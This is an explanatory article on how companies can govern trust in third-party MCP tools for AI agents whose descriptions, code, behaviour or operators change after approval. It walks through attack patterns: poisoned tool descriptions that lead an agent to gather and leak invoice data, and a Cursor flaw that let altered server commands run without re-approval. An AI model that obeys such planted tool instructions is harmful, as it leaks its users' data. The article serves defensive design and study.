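# Enterprise AI agents and third-party tools that change after approval: four ways of governing trust

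## How an approved tool can change after approval

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often without a person checking each step. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as "send email" or "look up invoice". Companies use agents to take over parts of ordinary office work. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, defines an agentic system as one in which automated processes make the decisions in a workflow that a person used to make.

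Many of the tools belong to third parties. Agents commonly reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for discovering and calling outside tools that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls it the de facto standard for this purpose (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading the main MCP software development kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

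Before a company allows an outside tool, it normally carries out an onboarding review of the supplier, the contract, the documentation and perhaps the code. The tool then goes on an approved list and the agent starts using it. The supplier continues to fix bugs, add features and switch hosting companies, and may one day sell the business. Any of these can change what the company approved.

### From tool list to tool call

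Suppose an accounts department has an agent that sends invoices to customers through an outside email tool, which the department has reviewed and approved. A clerk now asks the agent to send a customer the October invoice.

The host is the application in which the model runs, the client is the part of the host that manages the connection, and the server belongs to the email tool's supplier. Before the current revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on which version of the protocol to use. Now each request includes the version, and the client can make an optional discovery call to learn the server's capabilities beforehand.

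The client asks the server for its list of tools, and the server returns a tool definition for each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies what a definition contains, chiefly a name, a plain-language description and an input format, with optional extras such as icons and notes on the tool's behaviour. The email tool's definition might contain the name "send_email", a description such as "sends a message with one attachment", and fields for recipient, subject, body and file.

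The host puts these definitions and the clerk's request into the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model picks the email tool and fills in the fields. The client passes the call to the server, which sends the email and returns a result, such as a delivery confirmation. The result also goes into the context, so the model can report back to the clerk or start on the next invoice.

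Shen and colleagues point out that the model decides whether and when to call a tool based on the tool's description, which is free text that the protocol does not validate, and each input field can carry a description of its own. If a description says to copy some address on every message, the model treats that as another instruction. The clerk may never see it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond the Protocol* that the model receives the full description while the host's interface shows users a simplified one.

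Companies often find servers through a registry, a public catalogue. The official one held 49,562 records on 24 October 2026. Among them, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, counted 31,326 active entries with a usable address for a hosted server. A registry entry describes a server and where to find it, but the server itself supplies the tool definitions each time a client requests them. A supplier can therefore rewrite a definition without changing the registry entry, and a reviewer who reads only the entry won't see the definitions given to the model.

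### Local packages and hosted servers

How much of a tool a company can keep from changing depends on where the server runs. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes servers that run on the same machine as the client, hosted servers that serve a single customer, and hosted servers that many customers share.

With a local server, the company downloads a package of code and runs it. It can keep the copy it reviewed and refuse any other, a practice known as pinning. But two popular launch commands, npx for JavaScript packages and uvx for Python ones, fetch the server afresh at each run and clean up afterwards, as Song and colleagues describe. If the configuration names no exact version, the company runs whatever the supplier published most recently. The pin also has to cover the libraries the package relies on, because an attacker can bring in new behaviour through an updated dependency. Even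 a fully pinned email package has to send messages through a mail service, which the pin does not cover.

A hosted server's code runs on the provider's machines, so the company has no package to keep at a fixed version. The provider can replace the code at any time, and for every customer at once if they share the server. The company sees the tool definitions the server returns and the results of its calls. It can reject a changed definition, but it cannot make the provider keep running the earlier code.

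### What the protocol provides when a tool list changes

The current specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and to differ with the caller's credentials. Wang and colleagues add that a server can now return different tools depending on the capabilities the client declares in its request. So a reviewer testing under one account and an agent running under another may receive different lists from the same server, even if nothing has changed.

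A client can learn of a change by subscribing to notices. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived stream and names the kinds of notice it wants. The server must not send any other kind, and it confirms at the start which ones it will deliver. When the tool list changes, a server that supports notices "should" send one, which in the specification is a recommendation rather than an obligation. The notice does not identify the tool that changed or give the old and new wording. The Python kit's documentation, Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions*, summarizes it as "this changed, refetch if you care".

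The client's copy of the list can also expire. Each list comes with a freshness time, during which the client may reuse its copy instead of requesting the list again. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) gives an example of five minutes. The freshness time is only a hint, because the server may change its tools before the time runs out. A notice makes the copy stale immediately.

Both mechanisms are meant to keep the client up to date, but the better they work, the sooner an unreviewed definition reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, part of the TypeScript kit's documentation, gives a harmless example. A developer edits a tool's description from "Run the weekly report" to "Run the weekly report and email it", and the kit sends out the notice automatically. (On the current revision, a developer who serves the tool over the web has to publish the notice separately.)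 According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, the client kit can then fetch the new list and pass it straight to the application. No one in this sequence decides whether a reporting tool that can now send email is still acceptable.

Some clients don't act on notices that a tool list has changed. In *MCP*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, users complained that the program ignored these notices mid-session, so newly added tools never appeared. This also delays harmful tool definitions, but only until the client next fetches the list.

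The specification does not cover approval. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists July's changes, includes no version number for a tool definition and no hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes. It also includes no rule that a client must hold back a changed tool until someone has looked at it. SEP-1766, a proposal to make servers publish a hash for every tool, was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a team that builds software for intercepting MCP traffic. Such a rule may yet arrive, since the protocol's lead maintainers, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), have announced a move to two releases a year in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*. For now, whoever builds or configures the client decides whether to hold back a changed tool.

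The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client show the user a call's inputs before sending them. It also requires clients to treat notes describing a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The page on tools gives no test for deciding when a server becomes trusted or stops being trusted.

Most of the servers a company will meet do not yet follow the July rules, either. Wang and colleagues probed a random sample of 1,000 hosted servers from the official registry. In November 2026 they could observe the protocol version of 549, and 400 of those (73%) responded only to the old handshake. On these older connections, notices can arrive without a subscription, so a client that supports both generations of the protocol has to listen in two ways.

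### Four kinds of change

A definition change alters the tool's description or input format after approval. The email supplier might add an optional field for a second attachment and mention it in the description, a harmless and probably welcome change. Microsoft has described a harmful change in a setting similar to the accounts department's. In its example, a finance team's agent uses a third-party server to check vendors' bank details, which the team's service owner approved without a separate security review. An update then keeps the tool's name and user-facing summary the same but adds instructions to the description for the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to its next call, supposedly as a fraud check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent follows these instructions, and the server returns a plausible "validated"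 while passing the invoice data to the attacker.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and names no victim. Each action in it is legitimate on its own. The tool is on the approved list, the analyst has the right to read the invoices, and the outgoing call goes to an address the company allowed. Microsoft concludes that a change to a tool's description amounts to a change in the agent's instructions and deserves the same scrutiny.

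Package changes happen in locally installed code when the supplier publishes a new version or the company installs one. Version 1.4.1 of the email package might fix garbled attachment names, and version 1.4.2 might send a blind copy of every invoice to an address hidden in the code. Comparing definitions would catch neither change, since the definition can stay exactly the same in both cases. Pinning keeps out both the fix and the harmful change until someone decides to upgrade.

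A behaviour change is harder to see, because the tool acts differently although its definition, and perhaps its version number, stay the same. Hosted servers are especially prone to this. The email provider might rewrite its delivery queue so that messages go out faster, and nobody at the company using it would notice or mind. It might also begin replacing the bank account number on each invoice before sending it. The agent would make the same call and get the same confirmation, and the first person to find out could be one of the company's customers who has paid a stranger. A pinned local package can also change its behaviour, because its code can contain a routine that stays dormant until a certain date. The tool's replies can become malicious too. Song and colleagues list both descriptions and run-time responses among the places where a malicious server can plant instructions for the model.

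The last type is operator change, in which the host, owner, subcontractor or data practices behind the tool differ from those the company reviewed. The supplier might move to another data centre on the same terms, or it might sell the product to a buyer who keeps a copy of every invoice and sells information about who owes what to whom. The tool's code can stay the same in either case. MCP offers little help in noticing the change because it does not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity. Trust rests on the server's web address or its location on disk, according to Shen and colleagues, so whoever gains control of the address inherits the approval.

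One event can involve several of these changes. A sale may lead to a new version, which may have a new description. It is still useful to distinguish them because the evidence appears in different places. A client that kept the old definition can detect a definition change by comparing it with the current tool list. A package change leaves a new version or a different file. An operator change may appear only in a contract notice or a company filing, and the customer may see only the consequences of a behaviour change.

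Security researchers call the harmful cases rug pulls, but they define the term differently. Song and colleagues apply it mainly to a server that wins trust while benign and later plants malicious instructions in its description. They note that the protocol does not prohibit this. Shen and colleagues use it for a change in behaviour after an initial audit. The broad sense suits a company deciding what to trust. In this sense, a rug pull is a harmful change of any of the four kinds to a tool after its approval, whether or not the supplier planned it. If an attacker takes over an honest supplier's publishing account, the accounts department is in the same position as if the supplier had been dishonest from the start.

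### Four ways to govern the trust

The department approved its email tool based on a particular description, code and supplier, and that approval may no longer fit the tool in use. Four governance models address this problem differently. Under one approval at onboarding, the company examines the tool and its supplier thoroughly before first use and then relies on the result. Under re-approval on change, the company blocks a changed tool until someone has reviewed how it differs from the approved version. Under continuous monitoring, the company checks the tool's definitions, calls and responses, or its supplier, for as long as the tool is in use. Permission limits restrict the data, actions and destinations that the tool or the agent can reach, so that even a harmful email tool could send only certain documents, and only to existing customers.

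## The case for one approval at onboarding

Companies vetted outside suppliers long before AI agents existed. *Risky Business* (2019), a study of ways to measure a partner's security from outside, describes questionnaires and audits as the traditional approach. An onboarding review for an agent's tool follows much the same procedure but looks more closely at what the tool can do. Defenders of a single approval think companies should put their effort into this review.

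### What an onboarding review involves

The review starts with intake, when an employee in the accounts department requests the email tool and states what the agent will do with it and which data it will handle. A reviewer classifies the data, and the class determines how thorough the review will be. A tool that sends customers' invoices gets a closer review than one that fetches exchange rates. University staff described this step in interviews for *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024), a study of how universities acquire education software. Several stressed settling a tool's risk profile early, because a full assessment is slow and often takes several rounds of questions.

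The supplier then fills in a questionnaire. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025), such forms date from the late 1990s and spread after 2005, when the organization Shared Assessments developed a standard version. The typical questions listed in CybelAngel's *Security Questionnaires Are Not Enough* cover how the supplier protects data, manages incidents, trains employees and uses subcontractors. In interviews for *No Silver Bullet* (2025), small Danish suppliers said they found the process repetitive and demanding, and would rather have shown a certificate.

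For a riskier tool, the company also wants an independent check, usually a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls (the procedures and technical measures that protect customers' data). A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a past period, commonly between three and twelve months. So the reviewer has to check when the period ended and whether the audit covered the email tool or only the supplier's older products.

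Schoenfeld (2020) explains in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* why customers accept a shared report. Amazon's cloud division could not let every customer inspect its systems without considerable disruption, so it pays Ernst & Young to audit 92 controls on behalf of them all. The report may also list controls that customers have to run themselves, such as removing the accounts of people who leave. An article on Mondaq about a 2024 benchmark study of these reports advises customers to investigate if that list is missing.

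Next the company tries out the agent's tool by reading the definitions the server actually sends and calling every tool from a test account. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), a guide for companies that connect outside apps to ChatGPT, recommends having a pilot group of users with different access rights run the same prompts. The company can then check that a junior clerk's agent retrieves only what the clerk could open directly.

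The contract can require the supplier to report breaches, to give notice before it moves data or changes subcontractors, and to pay if it does not. European data protection law already requires a supplier that handles personal data under a general authorization to tell the customer before it adds or replaces a subcontractor that will process the data, so that the customer can object. That duty does not cover a reworded tool description or a new version of the code, so a company that wants notice of those changes has to negotiate for it.

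Finally, an administrator puts the tool on an allowlist. In ChatGPT's enterprise version, the administrator can enable an app for particular groups of staff and choose individual actions, which OpenAI sorts into reading and writing. Selecting all read actions also turns on a setting that allows future read actions, and selecting all actions of both kinds allows every future action. An accounts department that leaves this setting on for its email tool therefore approves in advance any such actions added later. The administrator can choose to hold new actions for review instead.

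### What app directories check

A company can rely for some of this work on AI developers, who run directories of tools for their own products. Anthropic automatically scans each submitted server for compliance with its policy and lists it as "Community" by default. It may select servers it considers highly useful for a slower review, in which staff test whether each tool works, and these servers can earn the label "Verified".

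Several of the criteria target poisoned tool definitions. A tool's description must match what the tool does, contain no hidden instructions and not tell the model to call other software that the user did not ask for. Separate tools must handle reading and writing. Anthropic's published directory policy also requires developers to verify that they own or control the web addresses their software connects to. But Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools after review.

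A developer makes such a change by updating the server, with no new submission. Changing the tool names shown on the directory page does require a reviewer's approval, so Anthropic checks changes to the listing more closely than changes to the tools themselves. An earlier version of Anthropic's guidance, *Manage your listing after publishing*, also stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current version omits this, and the directory policy promises "initial and ongoing reviews" without giving an interval.

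OpenAI asks for more at the start. Under its *Upload and submit your plugin*, a publisher verifies its identity as a person or business and proves that it controls the server's web domain by placing a code there. The publisher also gives the review team a test account, a video and eight test cases, five in which the tool should act and three in which it should not.

OpenAI used to lock a tool's name, input format and description after publication and require a new review for any change to them, according to the rule a developer quotes in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI now scans listed servers daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. If a check flags a change, the developer can correct it or appeal to the review team.

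Neither directory can assess what a particular company will send through a tool. A listing also gives the company no contract with the supplier. Companies can connect servers that never went through a directory, and OpenAI says it does not vet or certify those servers.

### Why decide only once

A supplier is most willing to answer questions and accept conditions while it still hopes to win the customer. Once the accounts department has built its invoicing around the email tool, a threat to leave carries less weight. The market for audits gives some support to this. No legislation explicitly requires SOC audits, but Schoenfeld notes that a company without one may lose sales contracts. A later version of the study, *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024), found that 29% of S&P 500 companies had these audits, which were associated with about $900,000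 a year in extra audit-related fees. Suppliers pay these fees because customers ask for the audits. A small company has much less leverage and may have to accept a hosted tool's standard terms or go without it.

Checking the publisher's identity also makes most sense before first use. If the accounts department installs an impostor's package, every later update comes from the impostor too, and reviewing those updates is a poor substitute for checking the publisher at the start. Asking the email company Postmark would have revealed that a package using its name was unofficial. That package later copied users' messages to an outsider.

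Defenders also point to liability. A contract settles in advance who pays for a leak, which gives the supplier a reason to control its own changes. A company that monitors a tool closely but has no contract may detect a leak and have nobody to claim compensation from. Contracts work best with established suppliers. The developer of a free package has usually signed nothing, and Schoenfeld points out that audit firms typically bear no liability for breaches at the companies they audit.

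Checking tools again after onboarding would also add work. Defenders of a single approval expect most listed tools to change rarely, in which case repeated checks would mostly confirm what the company already knew. Reviewers are already stretched. In *Trust, Because You Can't Verify*, one university employee said, "We really don't have the staff in security to check every single statement". Directories have queues too. In the forum thread *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer reported waiting almost two months for approval of a small fix to an app's interface. If every update needed something like the first review, a company would end up delaying security fixes or rushing approvals, which may protect it very little.

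Leverage, identity and liability are good reasons to review a tool carefully at onboarding, but they do not show that a company can skip later reviews. To justify skipping them, defenders of a single approval rely on tools changing rarely and on reviewers having more useful things to do.

### What yearly re-certification leaves uncovered

Defenders of onboarding approval deal with change by repeating the review, normally once a year. The supplier updates its answers and sends its latest audit report, and the company renews or withdraws the approval. The repeat review can catch slow changes such as a lapsed certificate, a new owner or an extra subcontractor. The company can also use it to remove tools that nobody uses any more.

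An annual review is slow to catch a sudden change. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day of the year, it will run for six months on average before the next review, and for nearly twelve at worst. SecurityScorecard's *The Questionnaire Trap* (2026) recommends that companies stop assuming annual reviews are enough. SecurityScorecard sells security ratings, so it has an interest in saying so, but the delays calculated here don't depend on its claim.

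The evidence is also older than the review. If the email supplier's audit period ends on 31 December and the company re-certifies the tool the following November, the newest tested evidence is more than ten months old. Suppliers often cover the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, so the company is again relying on the supplier's word.

Even a perfectly timed review can miss the change, because questionnaires and audits mostly cover how the supplier runs its business. Adding a line to the email tool's description doesn't change any of the answers, and the reviewer can find the new line only if someone kept the definitions approved a year earlier.

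### Do questionnaires and audits predict failures?

A company that approves a supplier only once is predicting how the supplier will behave, so it matters whether the documents in the file help predict this. The evidence is thin, and none of the studies below tests the prediction directly by following approved suppliers to see which ones failed.

The closest study is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, which looks at Israeli firms. It uses a compulsory government survey from 2020–21, which 2,020 of 2,500 firms answered. Each firm reported whether it had each of 20 security measures, much as a supplier does on a questionnaire, and whether it had to handle a cyberattack in the past twelve months. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of a government security directive issued in 2017. On average they had 15 of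 the 20 measures, and 46% had handled an attack.

In the raw figures, firms with more security measures had more incidents. Many firms buy security after an attack, and attractive targets buy more of it. To correct for this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a factor that is associated with having more security measures but should not otherwise affect whether a firm has an incident. They used whether the firm had fully implemented the 2017 directive. With this correction, more measures meant fewer incidents. Among the riskiest firms, large ones with high revenues that used e-commerce and cloud services, adopting all six basic measures (including two-factor authentication and up-to-date systems) cut the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

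That is a large effect, and it suggests that questionnaires ask about things that matter. I would be careful with its size, though.

The 384 firms that had implemented the directive reported an average of 15.8 measures, compared with 14.7 for the rest, and 42% of them had handled an incident, compared with 49% of the rest. After adjusting for size, industry and similar factors, the method attributes the difference in incidents to the extra measures. If those firms were also more careful in ways the survey did not record, the true effect is smaller. The incident count includes failed attacks, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. The firms were answering a statistics office, and a supplier answering a customer has more reason to make itself look good.

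The corrected result is also hard to use when a reviewer has to choose between two suppliers. It implies that a given supplier would be safer with more measures, but not that the supplier reporting more measures will have fewer incidents. In the raw figures, suppliers that reported more measures tended to have more incidents.

Other evidence is weaker. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (2025) reports a correlation of -0.15 between how organizations ranked supplier risk assessments and whether they had suffered a breach. Organizations that had suffered a breach tended to rank the assessments as more important, perhaps because of the breach, so the correlation is little evidence of whether assessments prevent breaches. BSI's *How an information security management system can help your business* reports that incidents fell at 51.6% of organizations certified to the security standard ISO 27001, but BSI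 sells certification, and the figure includes no comparison with uncertified firms. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study of Norwegian grid operators that found mixed effects from ISO 27001.

Better studies are hard to do because SOC reports are not public and breach records are incomplete. Schoenfeld had to collect data by hand to find out who gets these audits and what they cost. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is between 3 and 30 times the reported number. Researchers have had more success with measurements taken from outside a company. In *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) found that features of a company's digital supply chain significantly predicted its risk of a data breach.

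An audit report can also be worthless. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused the compliance start-up Delve of faking evidence and using audit firms that rubber-stamped reports (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Development Corporate, the investigation found identical boilerplate in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports, down to the grammatical errors. Delve denies the allegations. If they are true, the companies that relied on the reports may be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Malware hit one of Delve's customers, the AI project LiteLLM, also in March. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) adds that malware can still get into a certified company, since a certificate is meant to show that the company has sound policies.

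### The Cursor flaw

CVE-2025-54136, a flaw in the coding tool Cursor, is close to a pure test of "approve once". In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) of the security company Check Point investigated whether an attacker could turn a single approval into lasting access.

A project in Cursor can include a settings file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the developer's machine and, optionally, arguments for that command. When a developer opened a project with a new entry, Cursor prompted them once for approval and tied that approval to the entry's name alone. Someone with write access to the shared project could later change the command or its arguments and keep the name. Each time the developer opened the project, Cursor would run the altered command without prompting again.

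Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fix, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt again. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's machine. An assessment added to the record on 4 August listed no known exploitation.

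The flaw is a reason to reject approvals tied to a command's name, but not onboarding review itself or approvals tied to a command's content. The developer was right to approve the harmless command, and a longer questionnaire or a better audit would not have changed that decision. The mistake was applying the approval to a different command because it had the same name.

This only partly supports relying on a single approval. An approval tied to a tool's content lapses at the first change, and someone then has to review the new version or refuse it, so a single approval is enough only for a tool that stays the same. Cursor's fix kept the original prompt and added re-approval.

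Company allowlists can have the same weakness by design. An administrator who approves all of an app's future actions in advance is trusting the app's name, and so is an employee who relies on a "Verified" label after the developer has changed the tools. OpenAI and Anthropic document these arrangements openly, so they are not software flaws, but the approval still applies when the app no longer matches what someone reviewed.

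Cursor's fix also protects only the text of the entry. The supplier can still replace the unpinned package or hosted server behind it without changing that text.

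## The case for re-approval when a tool changes

Cursor's fix ties an approval to the text of a settings entry. Re-approval on change applies the same rule to the tool that the entry points to, covering both the definitions a server sends and the code a company installs.

Re-approval catches a change sooner than a yearly review, because software checks for differences when the client next fetches the tool list. Each review is also smaller, since the reviewer reads the altered words instead of assessing the whole tool again. The total work depends on how often tools change.

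### One altered sentence, step by step

Suppose the accounts department approved its email tool when the description read "Sends a message with one attachment." The MCP client, or a gateway program between the client and the server, has to record that approval in a form software can check.

The program first puts the definition into a standard form. A server sends its definitions as structured text, and the same definition can arrive with its fields in a different order or with different spacing between them. The program sorts the fields and removes that spacing so that these differences don't count as changes. It should not alter the text inside the fields, because the model reads that text exactly as sent, and an attacker can hide instructions in characters that a screen doesn't display. The record also has to cover everything the model will receive, including the description of each input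 field.

The program then computes a hash of the standardized text and stores it with the server's address, the date, the reviewer's name and the full definition. It needs the full definition because nobody can reconstruct the old wording from a hash.

Some weeks later the supplier changes the sentence to "Sends a message with one attachment and a blind copy to our delivery-check address." The tool's name and input fields stay the same. When the client next connects and fetches the tool list, the program standardizes and hashes the new definition, finds that the new hash differs from the old one, and withholds the definition from the model. The reviewer sees the old and new sentences side by side, with the added words marked.

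The reviewer can now ask the supplier why it wants copies of customers' invoices. If the answer is satisfactory, the program stores the new definition and hash with the reason for accepting them, and keeps the old record as history. If not, the department stops using the tool, or keeps using the old description as long as the server accepts calls based on it.

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, express the goal as an equation. For every call to a tool *t* at step *i*,

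def*ᵢ*(*t*) = def_approved(*t*),

so the definition in force at the call must be identical to the one the user approved. They show that software can verify this by storing a hash at approval and comparing it before each call, with a running time that grows at most with the number of calls multiplied by the number of tools. They estimate the delay at under two milliseconds per call, including a signature check, while a model typically takes between half a second and five seconds to respond. These are estimates for a design that they have not built.

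The check that compares tool descriptions with their approved versions has to run when the tool list arrives, because the model reads every description before it picks a tool. A check just before the call comes too late for a poisoned description. In Microsoft's bank-details example, the agent would already have collected thirty invoices by the time it called the altered tool.

Acharya and Gupta also describe a server that expands a tool's abilities gradually, so that each step looks minor. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve every step. Keeping the original definition lets the reviewer compare the latest version with it too.

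### ChatGPT's frozen snapshot

ChatGPT's workspaces for companies and universities have the fullest deployed version of this model. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that when an administrator first approves a server, ChatGPT takes a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. The developer's later changes have no effect in the workspace until an administrator reviews and publishes an update.

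The administrator presses a Refresh button to see what has changed. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, ChatGPT then leaves new actions switched off and shows changes to existing actions as a diff, which marks the differences between the old and new text.

If the email supplier adds its sentence about blind copies, the agent should keep using the old description. The input fields haven't changed, so calls still work, and nobody learns about the new sentence until someone presses Refresh. If the supplier instead renames the "recipient" field, calls based on the snapshot can fail. OpenAI notes that a tool may keep working after a compatible change, such as an extra optional field, but an incompatible change requires a refresh before anyone can continue.

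The error message does not suggest a refresh, and ChatGPT does not notify administrators that an app needs review. The first sign of a change may therefore be a clerk complaining that invoices won't send. An administrator who opens the diff at that point is under pressure to approve it quickly. A company can catch some changes earlier by refreshing on a fixed schedule, or by running its own program that fetches the live definitions and compares them with the approved ones.

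OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* lists three choices for actions an app adds later, and only "Disable new actions" amounts to re-approval. Another choice allows new read actions, but even a read action added to an invoicing app might give the agent access to every customer's bank details.

The "Disable new actions" setting applies only to added actions and leaves those already in use switched on. A company that uses an app from OpenAI's directory therefore still relies on OpenAI's own scans to catch a reworded description of an existing action. Some apps have no controls for individual actions, so the administrator can only manage access to the app as a whole.

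### Microsoft lets software review the difference

Microsoft is moving 365 Copilot in the opposite direction. Until now, a developer who built a Copilot agent on an MCP server had to copy the server's tool list into the agent's package. After any change to a tool, even a refined description, the developer had to update the package, resubmit it and wait for Microsoft to validate and republish it, which took days to weeks.

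In what Microsoft calls dynamic tool discovery, Copilot fetches the current tool definitions while the agent is in use and compares them with the last known set. Classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, screen every new or modified tool for harmful content and hidden instructions. Copilot activates changes that pass this screening and blocks the rest. Microsoft is introducing this for its own agents first and plans to extend it to agents from other publishers and customer-built agents.

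Administrators see a banner on an agent's details page warning that its tools can change. They cannot turn the feature off separately, so an administrator who objects has to block the agent or restrict who can use it.

The advantage is speed, which also helps when a supplier needs to withdraw a faulty tool. But a classifier may well pass the sentence about blind copies, since it resembles an ordinary product feature. A general screen for malicious text can't determine whether the accounts department wants its supplier to receive a copy of every invoice, because that is a question of company policy. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own advice to review a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's instructions.

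Anthropic has left more of the monitoring to users. In October 2025, its *Getting started with custom connectors using remote MCP* advised Claude users to watch for changes in tool behaviour, because developers may update their servers unexpectedly. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can also restrict a connected service's actions for everyone in the organization, but this does not hold back new tool definitions.

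Some of the burden of re-approval falls on suppliers when customers can't find a new feature. *Why recently added tools may be missing*, a help page from the personnel software company Lattice, lists possible reasons, which include that an administrator has not published the tool or that the client has not refreshed its list. Employees may also have to disconnect and log in again to grant the permissions the new tool needs.

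### Signed definitions

A snapshot shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. If an attacker took over the email supplier's server and rewrote the description, the reviewer would see the same diff as if the supplier had written it.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that would help separate the two cases. Under the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the supplier signs each definition with a private cryptographic key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The signed text covers the name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to this text requires a new version number and a new signature. An attacker who controls the server but not the key cannot produce a valid definition.

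After checking the signature, the client looks up its record of past approvals. It asks the user to approve a tool it has never seen, and asks again when a new version appears. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, the client logs possible tampering and asks again. If a server presents an older version than the approved one, the client logs a warning and leaves the decision to the company's policy. The company needs a rule for this case because an attacker might bring back an old version with a known weakness. Unless a developer added such a rule, the simplified code printed by Bhatt and colleagues would accept the older version and store it as approved without asking anyone.

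A tool's permissions can be expressed as scopes in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another. An email tool might have a scope for sending messages but none for reading contacts. A trusted identity provider would issue a token naming the tool, its version and its scopes. If the supplier later wanted access to contacts, it would need a new version with a wider scope, which the user would have to approve.

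Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible and reasoned through how it would resist attacks. They report no trials against real attacks, no timings and no study of how users respond to the prompts. They acknowledge that the checks add delay, that someone has to manage the keys, and that the design needs broad adoption by both suppliers and client developers.

A signature also can't show that a change is benign, since a dishonest supplier can sign a harmful version with its own key. Another weakness is that a tool can become harmful without any change to its definition. This could happen in the main example of a rug pull in *ETDI*, in which a wallpaper tool starts uploading financial documents from the user's computer while still calling itself version 1.0. The proposal allows a definition to include a hash of the technical contract for the server's interface,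 but the supplier provides that hash, and the server can upload files without altering its interface. Restricting the tool's access to files would be a better defence against this.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has not adopted the scheme, and its community has not yet decided how to classify changes made after approval. Its Security Interest Group lists for discussion whether they are "versioning, re-approval, or security events". If a reworded description is a versioning event, the supplier gives it a number and clients can adopt it like any other update. A re-approval event would stop the tool until someone agreed to the change, and a security event might lead the company's security staff to investigate the supplier. The group vets proposals and passes them to the responsible part of the project, so a working group would still need to turn its answer into a rule.

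### Pinning packages and waiting for new releases

When a server runs on the company's own machines, the company can record the server's code as well as its tool definitions. It names one exact version of the package and stores a hash of the file, so a different file under the same version number fails the check. A lockfile does the same for the libraries the package relies on.

Developers often specify a range of versions instead of a single release, and an approval that uses a range covers code the supplier has not written yet. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) gives the notation for JavaScript packages, in which "^1.0.0" accepts later minor versions, "~2.2.0" accepts later patches and "3.2.2" accepts only that release.

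A company that pins an exact version must decide on each upgrade, but few companies can read all the code in every new release. Many therefore add a cooldown, a fixed waiting period before they will accept a new release. This gives scanners, security researchers and other users time to find malicious code and get the release withdrawn.

William Woodruff made the case in November 2025 for dependency cooldowns, which delay the adoption of new package versions. Willison's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* credits him with naming the strategy. Woodruff examined ten attacks that put malicious code into software packages. Eight of them were discovered in less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

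Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the other release is unknown. The longest known time online was two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have blocked as many of these releases as a seven-day wait.

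Waiting to adopt new releases would change what many companies do now. Datadog found that half of the organizations it looked at had used at least one package within a day of its release. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing package updates, in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). Only 135 adopted its optional waiting period in the ten months to April 2026, and among those that kept a general delay, the most common choice was seven days. GitHub made a three-day wait the default in July 2026 (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, GitHub, 2026).

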